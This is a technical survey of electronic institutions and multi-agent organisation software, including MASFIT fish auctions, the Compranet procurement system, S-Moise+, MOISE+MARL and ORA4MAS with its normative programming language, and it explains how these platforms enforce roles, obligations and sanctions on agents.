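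The tournament took place in 2000 at the Technical University of Catalonia. Groups of students wrote 16 agents, which competed under rules the students did not control, and part of the students' course mark depended on how well their agents traded. In the final, the simplest of the four remaining strategies won, ahead of one that used reinforcement learning (learning from the success or failure of past bids). Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar compare the trading strategies but do not examine whether anyone could profit by cheating.

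### MASFIT: software agents among human buyers

MASFIT (Multi-Agent System for Fish Trading) brought software agents into real auctions. AUTEC proposed it together with the Catalan regional government and the auction houses of three ports, and the European Union funded the early development. Until then, a company buying in several ports had to send a representative to each. More bidders would mean higher prices for the fishermen, and remote buyers would save the cost of intermediaries.

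The designers could not rebuild the auctions around the software. Noriega, in *Fencing the Open Fields*, lists three requirements:

1. Bidding in each hall had to continue exactly as before, except that remote buyers could now take part.
2. Remote bidding had to follow the same conventions, including the same auctioneer, information and timing.
3. A remote buyer had to be able to take part in all the member auctions at once.

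The second requirement was technically demanding because the auctions called four prices a second, as Cuni, Esteva and colleagues report in *MASFIT*. An agent that received prices and sent bids over a long-distance connection would often have been too late. MASFIT therefore had the buyer's agent choose a limit price for a lot and send it to a staff agent called a remote control, which ran on the auction house's own computers and bid as soon as the price fell to or below the limit.

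Cuni and colleagues follow one lot of sardines through the system. Three agents had sent limits of 12.50, 12 and 10 euros to their remote controls in the port of Tarragona. When the price fell to 12.40, the first offer at or below 12.50, the remote control with the highest limit bid and won. Its owner had asked for four boxes from either Tarragona or Vilanova, another port in the system, and got three from this lot. The agent could look for the fourth in either port.

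The researchers specified the institution in ISLANDER and ran it on AMELI. Each physical auction house had a virtual counterpart, which owned the governor it attached to each buyer agent. Buyers could send any software they liked, since MASFIT did not test agents for competence or honesty, but the governor enforced the bidding rules on every agent. Noriega acknowledges that agents could choose little beyond what to buy and at what price, but considers this enough freedom for an auction.

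Each auction house also kept control of its own customers. A buyer had to register there in person or as a company before sending an agent, so an agent might be able to bid in Tarragona but not in Vilanova.

### Contracts behind the bids

Grounding is the technical and legal link that makes an action inside an institution count in the outside world. For a bid on sardines, the technical part connects the agent's message to the clock in the hall, the buyer's account and particular boxes, identified by their labels and weights. The legal part transfers ownership of the fish and makes the agent's owner liable for the price.

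Two sets of contracts gave MASFIT its legal basis. One, between AUTEC and the auction houses, made the virtual institution the actual regulator of trading, both in the halls and online. The other, between the auction houses and the buyers, bound the buyers to the rules. MASFIT could admit agents without testing them because an agent's owner was liable for every bid the system accepted, even if the agent overpaid.

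The contracts also dealt with buyers who won a lot and didn't pay. Noriega explains that the auction house owed the fisherman the price of every lot sold, whether or not the buyer paid. It therefore required buyers to set up a credit line or escrow (money held by a third party) when they signed. If a buyer defaulted, the house drew on that guarantee, up to its full amount.

Software failures needed similar treatment. If the system broke down during an auction, remote buyers might miss the fish they needed and sellers might get lower prices. AUTEC therefore committed to a level of service, with penalties for malfunctions, and an insurance policy might cover those penalties. Noriega describes how the contracts were designed but does not report how they worked in an actual default or breakdown.

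### The enforcer as a supplier of agents

AUTEC was in charge of enforcing the rules. It also supplied buyers with ready-made bidding agents, whose strategies they could adjust, because most fish buyers could not write such an agent themselves and would have gained little from MASFIT without one. But Noriega observes that this arrangement blurred the line between the independent market-maker and the buyers.

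The conflict could matter even if every governor applied the rules correctly. A rival who knew that a buyer's limit price was 12.50 euros could win the lot by bidding slightly more. MASFIT kept each agent's data private to its owner, but buyers had to trust whoever ran the system to respect that. A buyer who had written their own agent might reasonably wonder whether AUTEC's agents had an advantage in speed or information. Noriega doesn't report any such abuse.

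Sellers also had a stake in the institution, because AUTEC shared ownership of it with the regional government and the auction houses, which belonged to the fishermen's guilds. Noriega recommends checks and balances for such cases in general, but describes no specific safeguard against AUTEC favouring its own agents. One possible safeguard would have been an outside audit of the governors and remote controls.

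### How far MASFIT got

The published trial results are limited. The EU-funded pilot covered two auction houses, Tarragona and Vilanova. Cuni and colleagues simulated two buying strategies, one using a fixed price and one imitating the market, across many sets of user preferences. They also had some users check whether the agents' bids were reasonable and the purchases met their expectations. They do not report the number of users, the volume of fish sold or the effect on prices. The trial therefore supports the claim that agents could bid in working auctions, but it does not show that the market became more profitable for both sides.

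Accounts of MASFIT's commercial status differ. In 2004 Cuni and colleagues wrote that it was entering commercial exploitation. In 2006 Noriega described it as a working system in user adoption tests, and said commercial deployment was still waiting on AUTEC's business model. A year later he called it "a production system", again without sales figures. It is unclear what happened to it afterwards, or whether agents ever bought fish through it on a regular commercial basis.

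Remote bidding did find customers elsewhere. World Fishing, a trade magazine, describes EFICE, a network that connected the auction in Ostend, Belgium, with six in the Netherlands and let buyers log in over the internet. Together, these auctions handled a supply equal to 75% of the Dutch total. The magazine also quotes a Spanish buyer who, while at a trade fair, followed a French auction over another network, Pefa.com, and decided at once to have remote bidding installed at the office. Noriega had argued that remote buying would reach its full potential only with software agents, which can follow several auctions at once and use more information than a person can. On these networks people did the bidding, which suggests that many buyers wanted remote access even without software agents.

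### Compranet: procurement under a law

Compranet was the online procurement system of the Mexican federal government, and Noriega had helped design it before working on Fishmarket. The Comptroller's Office, which oversaw public contracting, built a prototype in 1995, began introducing the system in 1996 and completed it around 2002. The law required every federal ministry and agency, as well as state companies such as the oil producer Pemex, to use it for all purchases and construction contracts. Noriega counts it as an electronic institution because it fixed who could send which document, when, and with what effect. It did not require software agents, but some suppliers used them to search for contracts and the authorities used them to audit contracts.

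A purchase took one to three months and followed a standard sequence:

1. The purchasing agency published a call for proposals.
2. Interested suppliers paid for the detailed requirements and could ask questions. Every participating supplier saw the answers.
3. Suppliers submitted their bids, which remained secret until the award.
4. The agency awarded the contract, and Compranet published the winning bid.
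5. The Comptroller's Office registered the contract and audited its progress.

The software enforced the deadlines, but many other rules left room for interpretation. For instance, it takes judgement to decide whether an official has written the requirements to suit a favoured supplier. A losing bidder could appeal, and the Comptroller's Office could order the agency to repeat the whole process.

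Noriega explains that Compranet relied on two mechanisms for rules that the software could not enforce. The first was self-enforcement. Published information let suppliers watch for irregularities, suppliers and buyers had opposing interests, different officials checked one another, and misbehaviour carried significant penalties. The second was central authority. The Comptroller's Office could see every commitment, settle disagreements about the rules and impose sanctions quickly. In MASFIT, by contrast, the governors made it impossible to break the bidding rules, and nobody needed to interpret those rules.

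The difference came partly from the legal basis of each system. The MASFIT partners set up a private market by contract, so they could write rules precise enough for software and exclude anyone who did not accept them. Compranet had to implement a public law that applied to every federal purchase. Once the system was running, however, the government rewrote its procurement regulations to describe what the software did, including the conditions for a valid electronic bid and the procedure for an appeal.

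Running everything from one central site made the rules uniform and gave the Comptroller's Office visible authority in a market that Noriega describes as prone to corruption. However, a technical or political failure at the centre could affect all federal purchasing. The Comptroller's Office also belonged to the same government as the buyers, so suppliers had to trust that it would rule against other officials when necessary. Noriega gives no figures for violations, appeals or sanctions, so readers cannot tell how well the discretionary part worked.

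### A hotel information system

Noriega's third example applies the idea inside a single company. *Enabling Intelligent Organizations* (Robles Pompa, 2008) describes how TCA, a Mexican software firm, rebuilt its hotel management system around a simplified form of electronic institution. Agents represent the hotel's employees, databases and business rules, and an institutional agent determines which of them may act next.

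At check-in, for example, a receptionist enters the guest's arrival and departure dates. The institutional agent uses a business rule to validate them and calculate the number of nights. The command to save the reservation becomes available only after another rule has assigned a room. The receptionist therefore cannot save an incomplete booking, just as a MASFIT agent could not bid at the wrong moment.

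By 2008 the system was running in 80 hotels and affected the daily work of about 800 employees, so its use is the best documented of the three. Robles Pompa, who worked at the company, reports lower maintenance costs and says programmers could divide the work more easily. However, developers had to keep the separate stores of forms and rules synchronised, and designers had to know the whole system more deeply.

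These results provide little evidence about open agent societies. The company that runs the hotel system also controls its agents, so no agent has an owner with a reason to cheat, and the company can correct a faulty agent by changing its code. Grounding is also simpler, since most actions only have to update the company's own records and staff already work under its authority. The system does show that an electronic institution can support everyday business on a considerable scale.

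## S-Moise+: one manager for roles, groups and shared goals

Designers use Moise+ (Model of Organisation for multI-agent SystEms) to describe organisations, whose members share goals, unlike the traders in an electronic auction. The middleware S-Moise+ applies these descriptions at run time. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier explain both in *S-Moise+*, using a soccer team as an example.

A Moise+ description has three parts. The structural part covers roles and groups, the functional part covers shared goals, and the deontic part states which roles may or must work on which goals. Other models of the time concentrated on one of these, as ISLANDER did on norms. Moise+ keeps the structural and functional parts almost independent, so a designer can change a team's roles and groups without rewriting its shared goals, and only has to adjust the deontic part that connects them. Its developers used this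 to run a soccer team that changed its organisation during play, under the control of a special group of agents.

### The team and its rehearsed play

The structural part defines a team group with two subgroups:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Team | One or two coaches, exactly one leader, one defence group, one attack group |
| Defence | One goalkeeper, three backs, at most one leader |
| Attack | Five midfielders, two attackers, at most one leader |

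The goalkeeper, backs, midfielders and attackers already add up to eleven players, so the leader must also hold one of those roles. An agent may hold two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible. The designer also defines links between roles. An acquaintance link lets an agent know who holds another role, a communication link lets it send that agent messages, and an authority link puts it in charge of that agent. Authority includes communication, which includes acquaintance.

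The functional part consists of schemes. A scheme is a tree that breaks a collective goal down into goals that single agents can achieve, and it groups these into missions. An agent that commits to a mission becomes responsible for all its goals. The team's scheme is a side attack with three missions:

| Step | Goal | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the ball | m1 |
| 2 (in parallel) | Go towards the opponents' field | m1 |
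| 2 (in parallel) | Take up a position in midfield | m2 |
| 2 (in parallel) | Take up a position in the opponents' goal area | m3 |
| 3 | Pass to the agent committed to m2 | m1 |
| 4 | Go to the opponents' back line | m2 |
| 5 | Kick the ball into the goal area | m2 |
| 6 | Shoot | m3 |

The root of the tree, scoring a goal, belongs to all three missions. Designers build such trees with three operators:

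- Sequence, g = g1, g2: agents achieve g1 first and then g2.
- Choice, g = g1 | g2: agents achieve exactly one of the two.
- Parallelism, g = g1 ‖ g2: agents achieve both, in any order or at once.

The side attack uses only sequence and parallelism. In *Moise tutorial*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2010) explain that each plan takes a single operator. A designer who wants "get the ball, then either pass or dribble" must therefore add an intermediate goal for the choice.

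The deontic part permits a back to commit to m1, and obliges a midfielder to commit to m2 and an attacker to commit to m3. An obligation includes the permission. Roles inherit from one another. For instance, the goalkeeper role is a specialised kind of back, so the goalkeeper may also commit to m1.

### OrgManager and OrgBox

OrgManager, one of the two main components of S-Moise+, is a special agent that reads the organisation's description from an XML file and tracks the organisation's current state: the groups, the roles and missions of each agent, the schemes in progress, and whether each goal is unsatisfied, satisfied or impossible. Other agents can change this state only by sending requests, which OrgManager grants if they meet the preconditions.

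Each agent makes its requests through an OrgBox, a software interface that also carries its messages to other agents. The OrgBox sends a message only if a communication link allows it. When an agent asks about the state of the organisation, the answer includes only members the agent has an acquaintance link with.

Hübner and colleagues describe the OrgBox as very similar to AMELI's governor, but agents can bypass it more easily. They acknowledge that an agent could write to OrgManager directly in a standard agent language, and that the communication links would no longer be guaranteed if it had direct access to the message layer. The checks on roles and missions would still work, since OrgManager applies them itself.

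### Lucio takes a role and a mission

Suppose that an agent called Lucio asks to become a midfielder in the attack group. OrgManager checks four preconditions:

1. The group's description includes the role.
2. The group has room for another midfielder, up to the maximum of five.
3. Any role that Lucio already holds in the attack group is compatible with the new one within that group.
4. Any role that Lucio holds in another group is compatible with the new one across groups.

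The paper's text puts Lucio in the defence group, which has no midfielders, so the example as printed would fail the first check.

An example in the tutorial shows the difference between the third and fourth checks. An agent called Cafu is both midfielder and leader in the attack group, and these two roles are compatible only within one group. If Cafu gives up the leader role in attack and requests it in the defence group, the tutorial's simulator reports an error.

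Once the team has started a side attack, Lucio's role carries an obligation to commit to m2. OrgManager accepts the commitment if

1. the scheme has not finished;
2. Lucio holds a role in a group responsible for the scheme;
3. that role has a permission or an obligation for the mission.

Lucio meets all three conditions for m2 but would fail the third for m3, which belongs to the attackers.

By 2010 the model also limited the number of agents per mission. In the tutorial's team each mission has one place, so after one back has committed to m1, the goalkeeper's request for m1 fails even though the goalkeeper has permission. All five midfielders have a duty to take m2, but once one of them does, the duty lapses for the other four because the mission is full. The original algorithm did not check whether a mission was full, and listed m2 as a duty of every midfielder for as long as the scheme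 ran.

### How agents learn that it is their turn

Lucio is now responsible for three steps of the attack but should not start them all at once. OrgManager works out which goals are available with a recursive rule:

- The root goal is always available.
- A goal that follows another in a sequence is available once the earlier goal is satisfied.
- Any other goal is available if its parent in the tree is available.

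Suppose a back has just won the ball. Lucio's first goal, a position in midfield, is one of three parallel goals, so under the rule Lucio's permission to pursue it depends on their parent goal. The parent comes immediately after "get the ball", which is satisfied, so Lucio can move into midfield. Lucio must wait until the back has passed the ball before running to the back line.

When the back reports that it has the ball, OrgManager updates the scheme and notifies the committed agents through their OrgBoxes. The back's programmer doesn't have to write a message telling Lucio to move. In this respect S-Moise+ does more than AMELI, which shows agents what they may say next but includes no plan for reaching a common goal.

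In the tutorial's second example, three agents write a paper together. The editor writes the title, abstract and section titles, two writers fill in the sections, and then the conclusion and the references are written in parallel. The agents' programs contain plans for the separate tasks, and the scheme sets their order.

The tutorial's version of the rule is stricter. A goal becomes available only if some agent has committed to it and every mission in the scheme has enough agents. Under the original rule, a back could start the attack before anyone had agreed to shoot.

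### What OrgManager guarantees

Hübner and colleagues list four constraints that OrgManager upholds, all by regimentation. No group exceeds the maximum number of agents in a role, no agent combines incompatible roles, agents commit only to missions that their roles permit or require, and agents create only groups and schemes that the description provides for.

OrgManager can refuse a second goalkeeper, but it can't enforce minimum numbers because it has no way to recruit agents for unfilled roles. If Cafu gives up the leadership and nobody else takes it, the simulator marks the team as not "well formed", even though both subgroups are complete.

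S-Moise+ does not enforce authority links either. The paper calls them the only element of a Moise+ description that S-Moise+ does not ensure, and suggests that ensuring them would probably require changing how agents reason. A coach can order an attacker to fall back, and S-Moise+ will deliver the message, but the attacker can ignore it.

Obligations have much the same weakness, although the paper's abstract says the software "ensures that all agents will follow the organisation". OrgManager tells Lucio about the duty to take m2 but cannot make the commitment on Lucio's behalf. J-Moise+, a sister system for BDI agents, also leaves the commitment to the agent. In the tutorial's code, the standard plan responds to a new obligation by committing to the mission only if the programmer has listed it among those the agent desires; otherwise the agent does nothing.

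A committed agent may also fail to do the work. When the paper appeared, detecting and punishing violations of obligations were still future plans. OrgManager relies on agents to report their own results. The stated condition for marking a goal as satisfied is that the agent has committed to a mission that includes it. In the tutorial, the plan for writing the conclusion prints a line of text and reports the goal as satisfied, after which the scheme moves on to the next step. This is a harmless placeholder in a demonstration, but a dishonest agent could also report work it hasn't done.

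The rules for leaving have a similar gap. An agent cannot leave the organisation while it holds a role or a mission, and it can finish a mission only when each of its goals is satisfied or impossible. But the agent itself can declare a goal impossible. Lucio could commit to m2, declare all of the mission's goals impossible and leave without breaking any rule that OrgManager checks.

The published examples don't test any of this with uncooperative agents. The tutorial's basic S-Moise+ agent has no goals of its own. It pursues whatever goal is available, and if there is none, it looks for a role or mission to take on.

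### The central manager as a bottleneck

Because OrgManager keeps the whole state centrally, it can handle one request first and refuse the other when two agents ask for the last open attacker position at nearly the same moment.

The disadvantage is that every change in every group and scheme has to wait for the same agent. Hübner and colleagues do not measure the load on OrgManager, so its practical importance is uncertain, but the design suggests that running many short schemes or often reassigning roles would add a lot to it. One side attack requires three commitments and at least eight reports of satisfied goals, and OrgManager has to notify the committed agents as the scheme advances. Ordinary messages between players would add little, because they go from one OrgBox to another without passing through OrgManager. Messages add more to the load on AMELI's scene managers, but each handles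 only one scene.

A single manager is also a single point of failure. If OrgManager stopped, agents could no longer adopt roles or commit to missions, and a scheme would stall at its next step because no agent would learn that a new goal was available. By 2010 the researchers had stopped supporting S-Moise+ and moved to a platform based on organisational artifacts.

### Moise+ roles in reinforcement learning

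S-Moise+ can reject an agent's request but cannot change the agent's own goals. Developers who train their own agents can change those goals, and recent research uses Moise+ to do so. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Nobody writes their plans, so it can be hard to predict or explain how they will divide the work. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) presents MOISE+MARL, a framework that lets the developer assign roles and missions before training starts. The framework translates these into limits on actions and changes to the reward.

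A role becomes a set of rules that list which actions are permitted, given what the agent has seen and done so far. Each rule has a hardness between 0 and 1. At every step the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and if the number is below the hardness, the agent must choose from the list. A hardness of 1 blocks all other actions and a hardness of 0 blocks none. The developer can also attach a penalty to actions outside the role. This penalty matters more when the hardness is low.

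A mission becomes a bonus for reaching its goals. The framework multiplies the bonus by

1 / (1 − p + ε)

where p is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive number. If ε were 0.1, an obligation would multiply the bonus by 10 and a permission would multiply it by about 0.9. In S-Moise+ an obligation is information that the agent may disregard, whereas here it affects what the agent learns to pursue.

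The researchers tested the framework in four simulations: predators chasing prey, a team cooking game called Overcooked-AI, a warehouse, and the defence of a computer network. In each, they first trained agents without an organisation, using four learning algorithms, and kept the algorithm with the highest reward. They then trained new agents with the same algorithm and a hardness of 1. In three of the simulations, they also tried a simpler model with roles but no explicit goals.

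| Simulation | Reward, no organisation | Reward, roles only | Reward, roles and missions | Rule violations, no organisation | Rule violations, roles and missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 12.3% | 0% |
| Overcooked-AI | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 7.1% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 7.8% | 0% |
| Network defence | 162.4 | – | 188.9 | 12.2% | 0% |

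With roles and missions, rewards rose by 12% to 23%. Most of the gain seems to come from the missions. In Overcooked-AI, roles alone added less than one point, and adding missions contributed another 42. This makes sense because a bonus for each intermediate goal gives a learning agent more frequent feedback than a reward for the final result.

At a hardness of 1, there were no violations because the agents could not choose a forbidden action. When the researchers set the hardness to 0 in Overcooked-AI, the violation rate was 7.1%, the same as without any organisation. The experiment is therefore good evidence for regimentation, but it provides no evidence that the agents had learned to keep to their roles when nothing stopped them.

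Soulé and colleagues also measured "organisational fit", a score for how closely agents' behaviour matches roles and goals that software infers from their recorded actions. It rose from 0.43–0.50 to 0.83–0.91. Some increase was to be expected, because agents limited to the same list of actions will behave alike. The researchers acknowledge that they may also have biased the results by writing roles that covered every observation, so no agent met a situation for which its role had no rule. They expect the framework to work less well where roles are unclear or change over time.

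A doctoral thesis at LCIS, the group's laboratory, extends the approach to designing whole multi-agent systems. It treats design as a search for the agents' best joint behaviour within the organisation's constraints.

The group has also applied roles and missions to Kubernetes, software that runs online services on a cluster of machines and adds or removes copies of each service as demand changes. In *Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) divide the scaling work among agents that specialise in different failures, such as bottlenecks, crashes or floods of hostile traffic. They build a simulated copy of the cluster from recorded data and train the agents in it against a simulated attacker. Roles restrict what an agent may do, and missions give it intermediate goals. The trained agents then control the real cluster. The researchers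 report that the agents kept services running better than three existing systems under several kinds of attack. However, the operator must train all the defending agents, so the method cannot govern agents written by others.

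## Organisational artifacts: norms compiled into a small language

Under S-Moise+, every change in an organisation went through a central agent, OrgManager. The Moise researchers later replaced it with ORA4MAS (Organisational Artifacts for Multi-Agent Systems), which spreads the organisation's records and rules over many shared objects. In *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations*, Boissier and Hübner (2009) give two reasons for the change: a single manager scales badly, and it turns the agents into passive users of an organisation they have no part in running. Hübner, Boissier and colleagues (2010) sum up the second reason in the subtitle of *Instrumenting multi-agent organisations with organisational artifacts and agents*, "giving the organisational power back to ...".

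In the first version of ORA4MAS, programmers wrote the rules in Java. In a later version, a translator turns the designer's Moise description into norms in a small language, and the shared objects interpret these norms at run time.

### Shared records instead of a manager

An organisational artifact is a shared object in the agents' environment that holds part of the organisation's state and checks operations on it against norms. Unlike OrgManager, it is not an agent and never takes the initiative. Agents trigger its operations, such as adopting a role, and read its observable properties, such as the list of roles that still have room. Boissier and Hübner describe four main kinds:

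| Artifact | How many | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| OrgBoard | One per organisation | The Moise description and a register of the other artifacts |
| GroupBoard | One per group | Who plays which role, and which roles have room |
| SchemeBoard | One per running scheme | Who has committed to which mission, and the state of each goal |
| NormativeBoard | One per running scheme | The status of each obligation and permission |

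An organisation with three groups and ten running schemes would have 24 of these artifacts, and operators can place them on different machines. The artifacts also exchange information. For example, when an agent requests a mission, the SchemeBoard queries the GroupBoard to check whether the agent belongs to the group. Later versions keep the obligations in the group and scheme artifacts themselves.

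The artifacts run on CArtAgO, a platform for programming the environment that agents share. Agents written in several programming languages can use it. They call an artifact's operations directly, whereas under S-Moise+ they had to exchange messages with OrgManager in an agent communication language.

A SchemeBoard takes its scheme through three phases. Agents first commit to missions. Once every mission has enough agents, they work on the goals. The scheme can end when they have achieved the root goal. Each goal starts as "waiting". The artifact changes it to "possible" when its turn comes, and an agent changes it to "achieved" by reporting success. ORA4MAS therefore relies on agents to report their own work truthfully, as S-Moise+ did.

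### Artifacts detect, agents judge

S-Moise+ could refuse a request but did nothing when an agent neglected a duty. Boissier and Hübner divide the response to such a violation into detection, evaluation and judgement. An artifact can detect the violation, because comparing a deadline with the clock needs no decision. Evaluation and judgement need reasoning, so they are tasks for agents.

Suppose a writer misses the deadline for a section of a paper. The artifact marks the obligation as unfulfilled, and other agents can see this. One of them, either a specialised "organisational agent" or an ordinary member, then decides whether the lapse counts as a violation and whether it deserves a sanction. It may not count as a violation if the writer was waiting for somebody else's data.

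This arrangement gives members more influence than OrgManager did, but it also makes enforcement depend on them. An agent in charge of sanctions may be lenient towards agents it favours or do nothing, and in an open society someone other than the designer may have programmed it.

ORA4MAS also offers an indirect sanction through a reputation artifact, which publishes a score for each agent based on three fractions:

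- obedience, o: the share of its obligatory goals that the agent achieved;
- pro-activeness, p: the number of goals that it achieved without having to, divided by the number of goals times the number of schemes;
- results, r: the share of the schemes it joined that succeeded.

The overall score is a weighted mean,

e = (γo + δp + εr) / (γ + δ + ε)

where the designer chooses the weights γ, δ and ε. An agent that achieved nine of ten obligatory goals and no others, and saw three of its four schemes succeed, scores (0.9 + 0 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.55 with equal weights. A designer who cares mainly about reliability would give γ more weight.

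Boissier and Hübner distinguish this score from reputation, which the agents form among themselves and may base on other standards. They observe that a frequent violator might even be well regarded in an organisation where everybody breaks the rules. Agents can also manipulate the score, because obedience depends on what they report about their own work, and an agent that contributes little to a successful scheme gets the same credit for results as its colleagues.

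### A language with two consequences

Writing the rules in Java made experiments expensive, because the researchers had to reprogram the artifacts whenever they wanted to try a different meaning for, say, "commitment". Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010), in *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures*, therefore introduced the Normative Programming Language (NPL). An NPL program contains three kinds of statement:

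- A fact states something that holds, such as "mission mCol takes from one to five agents". Some facts come from the designer's description, and the artifact supplies others as the organisation changes.
- A rule derives new information from facts, such as the number of agents in a mission.
- A norm attaches a consequence to a condition.

A norm has the form

norm id : condition -> consequence

and only two consequences are possible:

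- fail(reason) makes the state unacceptable, which regiments the norm;
- obligation(agent, reason, goal, deadline) requires a particular agent to bring about a goal in time.

The language has no construct for permissions, because anything the norms don't rule out is permitted. A prohibition becomes either a failure or an obligation on somebody to deal with the breach. In this version of NPL, a sanction is also an obligation on the agent that has to apply it.

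Hübner and colleagues illustrate the choice with a conference that accepts papers of at most six pages. In simplified notation, the regimented version could be

norm length : submitted(P) & pages(P) > 6 -> fail(length)

where P is a paper and & means "and". With this norm, an attempt to submit seven pages fails. Alternatively, the conference could let the paper in and leave the decision to its chair, C:

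norm length : submitted(P) & pages(P) > 6 & chair(C) -> obligation(C, length, decided(P), now + 2 days)

Designers still describe roles, groups, schemes and missions in Moise, and the translator generates the norms as a program in NOPL (Normative Organisation Programming Language), which is NPL with a vocabulary for Moise organisations. Agents also still read the Moise description and never see the NOPL program. *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations* (Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, 2010) describes the translation for schemes, which produces three kinds of norm.

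One norm defines what commitment to a mission requires. A committed agent must achieve each goal of the mission by the goal's deadline, once that goal is ready and every mission in the scheme has a permissible number of agents. An experimenter who wants duties to begin before all the missions have enough agents can remove the condition on agent numbers from the translation without changing the Java code.

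Other norms protect general properties of the organisation. Hübner (2013), in *Moise specifications*, lists ten such properties, including the limits on roles and missions, the compatibility of roles, and a ban on reporting a goal before its turn. The translator regiments each property unless the designer names an agent to respond to breaches. NPL permits anything that no norm forbids, but in Moise an agent may take only the missions that its roles permit or require, so the translator includes among these norms one that fails if an agent takes any other mission.

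The designer specifies the remaining norms, such as "writers must join the writing mission within a day". Moise attaches this duty to a role. An NPL obligation needs a named agent, so the interpreter creates a separate obligation for each agent that plays the role.

### The life of an obligation

A new obligation is active. It becomes fulfilled if the agent reaches the goal by the deadline, and unfulfilled if the deadline passes first. It becomes inactive if the condition that gave rise to it stops holding. The interpreter updates these states in a loop, which in plain words is:

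The algorithm goes through each norm whose condition holds now. If the norm's consequence is a failure, the algorithm stops and returns "fail". Otherwise, it creates the obligation as active, unless the obligation is already on the list.

For each obligation on the list:
    Active, goal reached in time         -> fulfilled
    Active, deadline over                -> unfulfilled
    Active, condition no longer holds    -> inactive
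    Inactive, condition holds again      -> active
```

When the interpreter checks whether an obligation already exists, it ignores the deadline. Otherwise a norm with the deadline "now + 1 day" would produce another obligation on every pass, each due slightly later than the last.

Fulfilled and unfulfilled are final states. A writer who had to join by Tuesday morning and joins on Wednesday has still violated the obligation. The interpreter does not reissue the obligation with a later deadline, so it is up to other agents to press the writer to join.

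The artifacts notify agents whenever an obligation changes state, and each agent's programmer decides how it responds. The user guide from MOISE, the project behind the platform, demonstrates this with a writer agent called Carol, which commits when it receives an obligation to join the writing mission. If the obligation is for any other mission, Carol prints a message that it is ignoring it.

### Trying an operation on a copy

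NPL norms describe states of the organisation, but an artifact has to accept or refuse operations. Hübner and colleagues connect the two by carrying out each operation provisionally:

```
When an agent requests an operation:
    Save a copy of the artifact's state.
    Carry out the operation.
    Turn the new state into facts and run the interpreter.
    If the result is "fail":
        Restore the copy and return an error to the agent.
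    Otherwise:
        Publish the updated obligations and confirm success.
```

When an agent requests an invalid operation, the artifact returns an error and rolls its record back to the previous state, which is called regimentation by rollback. Designers don't have to work out which operations could lead to a forbidden state. For example, a single norm limiting the size of a mission applies to every operation that would exceed the limit.

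### Six writers for five places

The researchers' standard example is the paper-writing team from the Moise tutorial, with one editor and several writers. Hübner gives the following missions and time limits:

| Mission | Agents | Goals and time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Management (mMan) | 1 | Title, abstract and section titles (1 day each), conclusion (2 days) |
| Writing (mCol) | 1 to 5 | Sections (7 days) |
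| References (mBib) | 1 | References (1 hour) |

The time allowed for a goal starts when the goal becomes ready. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the paper takes 12 days: three for the title, abstract and section titles, seven for the sections and two for the conclusion. The references take up to an hour, in parallel with the conclusion. A separate monitoring scheme gives the editor two more missions, one for sanctions (ms) and one for rewards (mr).

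Hübner's version also limits the writer role to five agents, so a sixth would fail to become a writer. The example below removes that limit to test the limit on the mission. The clock times are invented, but the periods come from the published norms.

On Monday at 09:00 a group with one editor and six writers takes responsibility for a new paper. Nobody has joined the writing mission yet, so the following norm applies to each writer, A:

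norm join : writer(A) & members(mCol) < 5 & not done(mCol) -> obligation(A, join, committed(A, mCol), now + 1 day)

Six obligations now exist, all due on Tuesday at 09:00. By 10:00 four writers have joined, one of whom has also taken the references. The editor then takes the management mission, which it is permitted but not obliged to take. Every mission now has enough agents, so the editor must write the title by Tuesday at 10:00.

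At 10:30 a fifth writer joins. The mission is now full, and the condition "fewer than five members" no longer holds. The interpreter checks for success before it checks the condition, so the fifth writer's obligation becomes fulfilled and the sixth writer's becomes inactive.

At 11:00 the sixth writer tries to join anyway. If the designer has left the limit regimented, the norm is

norm limit : members(mCol) > 5 -> fail(limit)

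If the designer has put the editor in charge of breaches instead, the norm for the editor, E, is

norm limit : members(mCol) > 5 & editor(E) -> obligation(E, limit, committed(E, ms), now + 1 hour)

| Time | Limit regimented | Editor has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The count rises to 6, the interpreter returns "fail" and the artifact restores the copy with 5 | The count rises to 6 and stays there |
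| Just after 11:00 | The sixth writer gets an error | The editor has until 12:00 to take the sanctioning mission |
| 11:40 | Nothing is pending | The editor takes the mission, which fulfils the obligation |
| 12:00 | Nothing is pending | If the editor had not acted, its obligation would now be unfulfilled |

With regimentation, the attempt affects nobody else. The alternative lets the sixth writer in, which may be useful if, for example, one of the five is slow, but the extra member also has side effects because of the other norms in the program.

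The most serious is that one uninvited writer can suspend the whole team's obligations. Agents have to achieve their goals only while each mission has a permissible number of agents, and six is too many. The editor's obligation to write the title therefore becomes inactive at 11:00, although the editor can still write it.

The editor's duty to respond also depends on the overcrowding, and lapses when it ends. Suppose the sixth writer leaves at 11:20, before the editor has acted. The count falls back to five, the editor's obligation becomes inactive, and the intrusion has no consequences. The designer can prevent this by regimenting early departures, but then the sixth writer must stay until the sections are finished, and the mission remains overfull. The current version of NPL offers a better solution. According to the documentation from moise-lang, the project that maintains the language,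 a norm can now have separate conditions for creating an obligation and for keeping it active, so the editor's duty could outlast the overcrowding.

Even if the editor takes the sanctioning mission on time, it still has to work out whom to sanction. In Hübner's version, the obligation specifies the mission, its limit and the number of members, but not which agent joined last. The program also leaves the editor to decide what form the sanction takes.

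The duty to respond also covers omissions, which no artifact can block. If the fifth writer had not joined on Monday, a place would still have been free at 09:00 on Tuesday, and the remaining two writers would have violated their obligations to join. Under another published norm, the editor would then have had three hours to take the sanctioning mission.

### What restoring a copy cannot do

Rollback is safe only if an artifact runs operations one at a time. Suppose the editor reports the title as finished while the artifact is testing the sixth writer's request. If the artifact then restored the copy it saved at the start of the test, it would erase the editor's report. Hübner and colleagues therefore require each artifact to process operations in sequence, which CArtAgO supports.

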